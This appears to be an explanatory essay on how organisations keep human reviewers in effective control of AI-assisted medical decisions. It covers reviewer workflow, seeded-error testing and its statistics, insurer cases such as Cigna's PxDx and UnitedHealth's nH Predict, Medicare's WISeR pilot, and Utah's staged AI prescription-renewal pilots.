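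The AI in that trial scored close to 90 percent by itself, so its influence usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well physicians catch a rare error. It does suggest that the layout matters. The AI's answer came with a comparison of its reasoning and the physician's, including criticisms of both. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4 on the same six cases. Those physicians also had less experience with AI, which may explain part of the difference.

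Asking for the reviewer's judgment before showing her the AI's answer helps her keep correct answers she would otherwise give up, but it also helps her keep wrong ones. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people keep giving weight to their first assessment even where the AI is often more accurate. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists accepted an AI's advice more readily when it matched their own view. Showing the AI's answer first is reasonable if the AI is clearly more accurate and its errors are easy to see. The reviewer should go first when the decision is a refusal, because the organisation then needs someone who could have reached a different answer.

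The reviewer must also withhold her answer from the AI until it has recorded its own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently first. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48 percent of the cases sampled, compared with 3 percent when the AI hadn't been given them.

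*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. Notes from a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis made 14 of the 21 configurations significantly less likely to include it. The drop was 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. If a reviewer gives her opinion to a system that is easily swayed in this way, its agreement may only repeat what she told it.

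Letting the reviewer consult the AI when she feels unsure takes fewer resources. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes this among several patterns. But an overconfident reviewer will rarely consult it. Showing her the AI's answer only when it differs from hers avoids this problem, and also keeps her from being falsely reassured when the AI makes the same mistake.

This arrangement doesn't suit a queue that contains only proposed refusals, though. The reviewer disagrees with the AI there only when she wants to approve, so its answer would only push her towards refusing. The insurer should let her approval stand, and include the facts that count against the patient in the neutral list of evidence she reads at the start.

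### One reader or two

Having a second person check a decision is often called the four-eyes principle. The TechDispatch describes two versions. In sequential review, the second reader sees the first reader's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, both read the file without knowing what the other thinks. Sequential review can be quicker, but the second reader may defer to her colleague much as she might defer to software. Parallel review avoids this but requires two full readings.

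If each reader catches 60 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, two readers working in parallel catch 84 percent between them. Their misses will be related if both rely on the same AI summary, so both need to start from the records. Each may also read a little less carefully, knowing that someone else will read the file.

An insurer can limit the cost by using a second reader only for refusals. Suppose a refusal takes effect only if two clinicians both refuse, and each wrongly refuses 10 percent of the requests that deserve approval. If their mistakes are unrelated, wrongful refusals fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. But if each also wrongly approves 10 percent of the requests that deserve refusal, wrongful approvals rise from 10 to 19 percent, because either clinician can approve. That trade is probably right for most treatments, since the patient bears the harm of a wrongful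 refusal, but for a risky operation of doubtful benefit a third clinician should settle any disagreement.

### What reviewers record

The TechDispatch suggests that reviewers might have to give reasons when they reject an output. If an organisation asks for reasons only then, agreeing becomes the easier choice. For a reviewer with 12 minutes per file, a three-minute explanation would take up a quarter of that time, while agreeing takes one click.

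The form should therefore have the same questions whatever she decides: which passage settled the case, what the strongest opposing evidence was, and why it didn't change her mind. The software shouldn't fill in any answers. Tired reviewers will still paste in stock phrases, but it's hard to name a page and the best contrary evidence without opening the file.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't decide. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for correct answers made them more willing to override the advice, but they still withheld judgment only 7 percent of the time when they had it. On an insurer's form, "cannot decide" should lead to a request for the missing document or a referral to a specialist,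 and it shouldn't count against the reviewer.

### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes and an insurer receives 400 files a day. Reviewing them all takes 80 hours. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the insurer needs 14 reviewers. If one of them is ill, the other 13 can supply only 78 hours, which leaves ten files unread at the end of the day.

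With three reviewers, the insurer has 18 hours of review time, or 2.7 minutes per file. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of ten to twelve minutes on a short written case. The insurer's reviewers can't read a patient's records in 2.7 minutes, so they will read the AI's summary and agree with it. Time pressure also makes people rely on the AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway towards an AI's estimate on average, and they moved further under time pressure.

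An insurer in this position can hire more people, cut the volume (for example, by no longer requiring advance approval for treatments it almost always approves), or narrow the review to selected cases. It can also stop claiming that a person reviews every file and accept the legal consequences of automated decisions. That last option isn't available for refusals that the law reserves for a clinician.

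Narrowing the review saves the most. Suppose the software can safely approve 280 of the 400 requests, and clinicians would refuse 60 of the remaining 120.

| Arrangement | Readings a day | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every file | 400 | 80 | 14 |
| A person reads only the 120 files the software can't approve | 120 | 24 | 4 |
| The same, plus a second reading of 60 refusals and a check of 14 automatic approvals | 194 | 38.8 | 7 |

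Three reviewers can complete only 90 careful readings a day, so even the second arrangement would add 30 files to the backlog daily. The TechDispatch accepts that an organisation with very many cases may have to review a sample, but warns that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case.

The insurer should base the 12-minute figure on measurement. It can time clinicians on ordinary files with the AI's draft hidden, and include long files because a few 200-page records can take up an afternoon.

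### A specification for reviewing proposed refusals

This specification is for an insurer in a state where software may propose a refusal but a clinician must decide. In Texas, where it is unclear whether the law allows such proposals, the insurer should turn them off and keep the rest of the specification.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | A clinician with the licence the state requires and experience of the condition |
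| Training | Before starting, and after each major software update, she works through recent files that the software got wrong |
| Authority | She can approve any request without a manager's consent. Her pay and appraisal ignore overrides, refusals and savings |
| Time | The insurer staffs for 12 minutes a reading on average and sets no individual quota |
| Software's proposal | The software records it before any clinician gives a view. Nobody who decides the case sees it |
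| Screen | Original records, facts linked to highlighted passages, evidence for and against each criterion, and a list of unreadable pages |
| First reading | The clinician chooses "approve", "refuse" or "cannot decide" |
| If she approves | The approval takes effect |
| If she cannot decide | The insurer asks for the missing document or sends the file to a specialist |
| If she refuses | A second clinician reads the records without seeing the first clinician's view |
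| Final outcome | A refusal takes effect only if both would refuse. If they disagree, the insurer approves, except that a third clinician decides on high-risk treatments |
| Record | For every outcome, the deciding passage, the strongest contrary evidence and the clinician's reason for discounting it |
| Refusal letter | The first clinician corrects and signs it, and gives the reasons in plain language |
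| Overload | The insurer adds clinicians or requires advance approval for fewer treatments. It doesn't shorten the readings |

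## Checking that the reviewer still decides

An insurer could meet every requirement in that specification at launch and find a year later that its clinicians sign whatever the software has prepared. The clinicians would still have formal authority, but to check whether they still have effective authority, the insurer has to measure how they handle files, especially when the software is wrong.

### Why the agreement rate isn't enough

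The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases where the reviewer's decision matches the AI's proposal. The rest are overrides. A high agreement rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

Suppose the AI is right 98 percent of the time. A perfect reviewer overrides the AI in the 2 percent of cases it gets wrong and agrees with it in the other 98 percent. A reviewer who overrides 2 percent of cases at random, without opening a file, has the same agreement rate. The table shows the average results for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

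| Reviewer | Agreement rate | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 98% | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Never overrides | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The random reviewer leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as having no review at all.

The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer can have caught. If an audit finds that the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases and she overrides only 0.1 percent, she has caught at most one error in 20, even if all her overrides were correct.

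The specification requires hiding the AI's proposal from clinicians. Because they can't copy the proposal, their agreement with it is more informative, but errors in the extracted facts can still mislead them.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a case with a known mistake, placed in a reviewer's queue to measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes. Airport security uses the same method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An insurer could reuse an old spinal fusion request, removing the physiotherapy letter from the extracted facts but leaving it in the scanned records. A clinician who reads the records will approve the request, and one who relies on the extracted facts will probably refuse it.

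Suppose clinicians catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70 percent. With so few cases, luck could have moved the result a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed catch rate (0.7), *n* is the number of seeded errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is about 56 to 81 percent. Catching 140 of 200 errors would narrow it to about 63 to 76 percent.

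Fifty seeded errors are enough to assess a team but not its individual members. On a team of seven, each reviewer would get about seven errors, which is too few to tell whether someone who caught four is excellent or careless.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. The 35 might consist of 24 of the 25 misread dates and only 11 of the 25 missing letters, so the insurer should report each type of error separately. It should also mix in ordinary files that the software handled correctly, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

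Seeded errors also test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of. Using the software's real past errors makes the test more realistic, but the insurer knows about those errors because someone caught them, so they may be easier to catch than the ones nobody has noticed.

Testing must not put patients at risk. If an insurer plants an error in a live request and the clinician misses it, a patient could be denied an operation. It is safer to use closed cases, remove the patient's identity, and block any decision from reaching a patient, a doctor or the payment system. Someone also has to intercept the clinician's queries, or she may call a real clinic about a test request.

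The insurer should tell reviewers that it plants errors in some files, but not which ones. It should use the results for training and staffing rather than discipline, because reviewers who fear punishment will look for signs of a test file instead of considering what the patient needs. Testing also takes clinicians' time away from real requests. At 12 minutes each, 50 test files take ten hours.

### How often to seed

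Seeding files with errors changes how often reviewers catch them. In the visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed a much smaller share of targets when targets were common. A test in which half the files contain errors will therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

Suppose 2 percent of ordinary files contain an error. Adding one seeded file to every 49 ordinary ones raises the share to about 4 percent, which is still low enough to resemble normal work. If clinicians read 120 files a day, the insurer will have results from 50 seeded files in about a month.

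More frequent errors could also keep reviewers alert. In a later paper, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people were less willing to report a target when targets were rare, so they missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them afterwards. An insurer could try the same with weekly practice files, but it should check whether reviewers then overturn more correct outputs. It should measure the catch rate separately, at the error frequency it intends to keep.

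### Reading time, spread and blind re-decision

The insurer can compare the time a clinician spends on a file with the time needed to read it. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word record takes 12 minutes. If she refuses the request after 90 seconds, she hasn't read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she has, since the file may have been open while she did something else. A quick approval can be proper if the letter that settles the request is on the first page.

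The spread in clinicians' refusal rates is informative if the insurer assigns files at random. When clinicians refuse about half of 100 files each, chance alone will often move a clinician's rate by up to ten percentage points. If one refuses 30 percent and another 65 percent, the outcome depends too much on who reviews the file. But a very small spread isn't necessarily good, because clinicians who all copy the software will always agree.

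Blind re-decision tests the software's influence more directly. Another clinician decides a random sample of files again from the original records, without seeing the software's output or the earlier decision. Clinicians disagree even without software, so the insurer also needs to measure how often two unaided clinicians disagree. Suppose unaided pairs disagree on 10 percent of files, while the live decisions differ from the blind ones on 18 percent. If the live decision matches the software's proposal in most of the extra disagreements, the software is probably influencing the decisions. That influence may be improving them, so a panel should judge which decision was right in the disputed files.

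### What appeals can show

Appeals reveal mistakes that an insurer might never look for, but only among people who appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of those refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals.

The insurers therefore reversed about 10 percent of all their refusals. The error rate is 10 percent if every reversed refusal was wrong and every unappealed one was right, but over 80 percent if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. It could be below 10 percent if many appeals succeeded because of new documents.

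An insurer can narrow this range by recording whether each successful appeal relied on evidence already in the file. It can also have clinicians re-decide a random sample of unappealed refusals without seeing the original decisions.

### Cigna's PxDx

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx. The system checked whether Cigna covered the test or procedure for the diagnosis given, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each.

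Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple software that matches codes without AI to speed up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care.

That reply is relevant to how much harm the refusals did, though patients may still have to pay the bill. It doesn't explain how a doctor could have exercised medical judgment in 1.2 seconds. Cigna could argue that matching codes doesn't require medical judgment, but then the software made the decision and the doctor's signature added nothing. On this evidence, the doctors had formal authority over the refusals, but whoever wrote the matching rules had effective authority.

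Patients have sued Cigna, and the court has not yet ruled on whether they can sue as a class. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October 2026 to request class status and Cigna until 23 December to oppose it.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict is harder to settle because the software may have influenced refusals to pay for care without recommending any. It compares a patient in a nursing facility with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care.

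UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it, and that they pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide individually without relying on nH Predict.

The same filing acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. An estimate of 17 days could therefore prompt a review around day 17, and possibly a refusal, even if the physician never sees the estimate. Medicare requires periodic reviews anyway, and UnitedHealth maintains that coordinators choose the dates using their own clinical judgment.

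Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, cites internal documents that suggest otherwise. According to the documents, staff had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the software's projections and risked discipline if they missed it. The target would leave some room for judgment if it applied to the average over many patients, but almost none if it applied to each patient, since 1 percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours.

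The "90 percent error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes, according to Potter, from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that they won about 90 percent of those appeals. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 reversals are a reason to investigate, but they provide almost no evidence about the 9,980 refusals that patients did not appeal.

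In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the nH Predict software. UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, so the increase can't show which of them caused it.

Federal Medicare law displaced most of the plaintiffs' original claims. In the remaining claims, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The March order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on coordinators' evaluations and pay, and on its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The judge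 postponed deciding whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

In May 2026, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September, it extended one deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (*Minute Entry*, 2026), so the trial may come later.

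### Who refuses care under WISeR

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, needed an epidural steroid injection as part of a planned procedure. Medicare's WISeR pilot refused it three times. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that Magnuson learned at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. But according to the same article, CMS requires a clinician at the technology company to review any refusal by the AI. Both accounts could be true if a clinician signed a refusal that the software had effectively decided.

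CMS audits the companies' decisions, cuts their pay for inaccuracy and can remove a company that is often wrong. However, records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

Appeals are a weaker check here than they look. After a refusal, a doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, but a formal appeal requires a denied claim, and there is no claim unless the patient has the treatment anyway. If the doctor gives up, the case never appears in the appeal figures, and the company may still earn its share of the savings.

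The results so far are concerning. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, handles Magnuson's state of Washington and refused more requests than it approved. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions", Hanson reports. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

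Other companies were late too. In February, 459 cases at Genzeon in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter in Arizona had sent no letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. EFF's records also contain complaints from Ohio medical providers about patients crying in pain while they waited.

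These delays harm patients, but they don't show who is deciding. Clinicians may be slow because they read everything, or a backlog may push them to sign without reading. Unfinished software can also lead to approvals rather than refusals. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was.

The approval rates from Texas could be more revealing. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that they rose from about 62 to 84 percent after physician review, so physicians approved about 58 percent of the requests that had initially failed. If they were checking the software's proposed refusals, they were clearly willing to overrule it. But if a clinician had already signed those refusals and the physicians only saw them on resubmission,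 many of the earlier reviews were probably poor or based on incomplete files. The published figures don't show which happened.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. That transfer is from the government to contractors, whose own clinicians could still be making every decision.

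The rules require a clinician to decide every refusal, but the evidence doesn't show whether AI is deciding some of them. Published accounts don't report how long clinicians spend on a refusal or how often they reject one that AI has proposed. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for approval, refusal and appeal rates in each state, according to the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026). Those rates would help, but CMS would learn more about who decides from review times, seeded errors and blind re-decisions.

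### When to retrain, cut caseloads or suspend the tool

An organisation should choose its thresholds before it sees the results, because managers with a backlog will be tempted to explain away a bad result. No law sets these thresholds. Those below are a starting point for the insurer in the specification, whose clinicians decide on refusals. They use a minimum catch rate of 60 percent, the rate in the earlier cost calculation. Review could pay for itself at a much lower rate, but many more errors would then affect patients.

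| Action | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Retrain reviewers | They have enough time but catch fewer than 60 percent of one type of seeded error, out of at least 25 |
| Cut caseloads | More than 5 percent of refusals in a month took less time than reading the file requires |
| Suspend the tool | After retraining or lighter caseloads, the whole 95 percent interval for the catch rate is below 60 percent |
| Suspend the tool | A panel finds that more than 5 percent of a random sample of 200 refusals were wrong on the evidence in the file |
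| Suspend it for the affected files at once | The software has a fault that reviewers can't see, such as dropping one clinic's letters |

The team that caught 35 of 50 seeded errors passes overall, but catching only 11 of the 25 missing letters would trigger retraining. The interval for that result runs from about 27 to 63 percent, so the clinicians' true catch rate may be above the minimum. Retraining is a small enough burden to justify on weak evidence. If they caught only 20 of 50 errors in the next test, the interval would be about 28 to 54 percent, and the insurer should suspend the tool.

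During a suspension, clinicians work from the original records alone. This takes longer, so the insurer needs a plan, such as temporarily waiving the advance approval requirement for low-risk treatments. The insurer should also reopen the refusals issued since the last satisfactory test, starting with patients who are still waiting for care.

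## Handing a decision to AI in stages

Measurements that can justify suspending a tool can also justify giving it more authority. If clinicians almost never need to correct the software on simple requests, an insurer may reasonably want to stop paying them to approve each one. In a staged transfer, the insurer gives the software that authority step by step, taking each step only if the results so far are good enough.

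A typical transfer has three stages. A person approves every outcome before it takes effect, then reviews every outcome soon afterwards, and finally reviews only a sample. The software gains final decision authority at the second stage, because its outcomes can then take effect without anyone's approval, even if a person reviews all of them the next day. The third stage also removes the review of every outcome, so most errors go unnoticed unless someone complains.

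The organisation should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before it starts. These should include a minimum number of cases, a maximum rate of serious errors, and evidence that reviewers notice errors, for example from tests with deliberately planted errors. It also needs conditions for returning to an earlier stage, such as a serious error, a jump in disagreements or a major software update. An organisation can't go back if it has already dismissed the reviewers it would need.

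### How Utah's pilot works

In January 2026, Utah began testing this approach in a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions online. The state senator who sponsored the underlying law described the principle as "doctor, not device", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That principle fits the pilot's first phase better than its later ones.

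A patient confirms her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and whether the drug is still working. If it judges a renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192. The system may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Doctronic also chose to leave out injectable drugs.

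The system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can also refer it to a physician.

Ordinarily, only licensed clinicians may authorise prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title, sets out the terms on which Utah set this rule aside. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct, such as practising without a licence, against Doctronic for these renewals. It made a similar promise to clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber and never deal with the patient. A clinician's name could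 therefore appear on a renewal she played no part in deciding.

The promise holds only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It doesn't affect federal law or an injured patient's right to sue.

### How many cases physicians must review

Reports differ on how much physicians have to check. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but under the signed agreement they approve renewals for the first 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a per-class rule would have required at least 2,250 approvals before the AI could act alone.

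In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement as signed requires physicians to review all of them. The plan may have changed since then, because the Office's director can amend it in writing.

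The agreement is much vaguer about results. It lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no scores that Doctronic must reach. It also doesn't specify what result would send the pilot back a phase, although the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The state could therefore reach the count of 250 without an agreed way to decide whether the AI had passed.

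### The results from May 2026

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI proposed renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first physician to review each proposed renewal agreed with the AI 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and either the first or the second physician agreed with the AI on 97 percent of all proposed renewals.

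*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave readers the 97 percent figure. But that figure counts a case as agreement if either physician agrees, which can only raise the rate. Suppose the system receives 1,000 requests and proposes renewing 720. The first physician agrees with about 655 and questions about 65. The second physician reviews only those 65 and accepts about 43, which brings the total to 698, or 97 percent. The 655 get no second review, though a stricter physician might have objected to some of them.

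Under this rule, two people who decided by tossing coins would be counted as agreeing with the AI 75 percent of the time, although each would agree only half the time.

Having two physicians review every case would give a fairer count. If the second physician were as strict as the first, each would agree with the AI in 91 percent of cases, and at least one would agree with it in 97 percent. Both would agree with the AI in 85 percent (91 + 91 − 97), and they would disagree with each other in 12 percent. The same results can therefore produce an agreement rate of 85, 91 or 97 percent.

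The estimate also gives some support to Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the 9 percent is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between competent doctors rather than AI error.

The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so they could easily have missed a problem the AI never asked about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list better record requirements among later improvements. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

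Physicians considered 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious, which would be about 87 of the 280 escalations in 1,000 requests. The state welcomed overcaution in a new system, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the May results will be for a more cautious system than the one patients use.

The published results give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase about two months later, so the results probably cover no more than 250 patients, though some patients renewed several drugs. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have proposed renewal in 180, and the 95 percent interval for the first physicians' agreement would run from about 86 to 94 percent.

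### What zero serious errors can establish

Disagreement over a missing laboratory result is rarely dangerous. For patients, the more important figure is how often the AI would renew a drug that could seriously harm them. Suppose physicians check *n* cases and find no such error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

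(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The limit is about 1.2 percent with 250 cases and about 0.24 percent with 1,250, the total for Doctronic's first two phases if each patient makes one request. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but at 0.24 percent a system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make about 240 serious errors.

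The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share *r*, the limit becomes approximately 3/(*r* × *n*).

| Cases with no serious error found | Limit if reviewers notice every error | Limit if they notice 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Physicians were approving every renewal, so this reassuring result reflects the AI and the physicians together. The risk ratings of cases where the physicians and the AI disagreed are more informative about the AI itself, and Doctronic rated the reported cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system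 found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

An overall limit can also hide a dangerous weakness with particular drugs. A sample of 250 patients and about 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. If ten of those patients took blood thinners and the AI made no serious errors with them, its true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent. It would be safer to transfer authority one group of drugs at a time, and to require more cases for the drugs that do the most harm when wrongly renewed.

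Sampling creates a similar problem later. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update causes serious errors in 1 percent of them. A 5 percent sample, or 50 renewals, has only a 39 percent chance of including any of the errors, and a 10 percent sample has a 63 percent chance. The organisation should therefore return to reviewing every case after a major update, rather than wait for the monthly sample to reveal a fault.

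### Later pilots and their targets

Utah has set clearer targets in some later pilots. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not for controlled substances or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI's rate of agreement with physicians must exceed 98 percent for the first 250 requests and 99 percent for the next 1,000.

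Utah expanded the programme again in October 2026. Nolla Health's AI can now issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments, which goes beyond renewing what a doctor has already chosen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other new pilots that had not begun by 8 October. August AI will authorise routine renewals, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women.

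According to Vaidya (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026), all three could eventually operate without human review. Utah also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, joined the experiment (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

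The Nolla figures below come from the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different review schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third.

| Pilot | Approval before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Sampling | Target for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figures in the agreement |
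| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

Whether an AI meets these targets can depend on how the state counts agreement, so a target means little until someone defines it. Doctronic's results would meet Nolla's 95 percent target if either physician's agreement counted, but not if only the first physician's did. They would miss Legion's target either way. The drugs and patients differ, so this doesn't show that Doctronic's AI is worse.

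A very high target for agreement also favors unusually simple cases and reviewers who stop objecting. If competent doctors disagree with each other in about 12 percent of cases, an AI will struggle to reach 98 percent agreement any other way. Anyone who sets an agreement target therefore also needs to test the reviewers, for example by planting errors to see whether they catch them.

Nolla's requirement of no serious adverse events is sensible for acne creams, but meeting it doesn't establish that such events are rare. If 100 patients have none, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

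### An AI arbitrator without the final say

Some organisations may never want to move past human approval. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes in the US, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The AI analyses their submissions and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

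This division suits arbitration better than Utah's later phases would. US courts rarely overturn an arbitration award, even one with errors of fact or law, so reviewing awards afterwards would do little for the losing party. A physician who finds a bad renewal the next day can still phone the patient. Renewals are also numerous and similar enough for an error rate to be informative, while one construction dispute reveals much less about the next. The parties to an arbitration are also owed a judgment from someone who can take responsibility for it.

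Like an insurer's clinician, the human arbitrator should read the evidence before the draft if she is to keep effective authority.

### Who should authorise each transfer

Utah's dispute with its doctors was largely about who had the right to authorise the pilot. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. The Office can grant a waiver only if the agency that regulates the industry takes part, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The parties signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025, but the state's medical licensing board learned of it only after the system went live.

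On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

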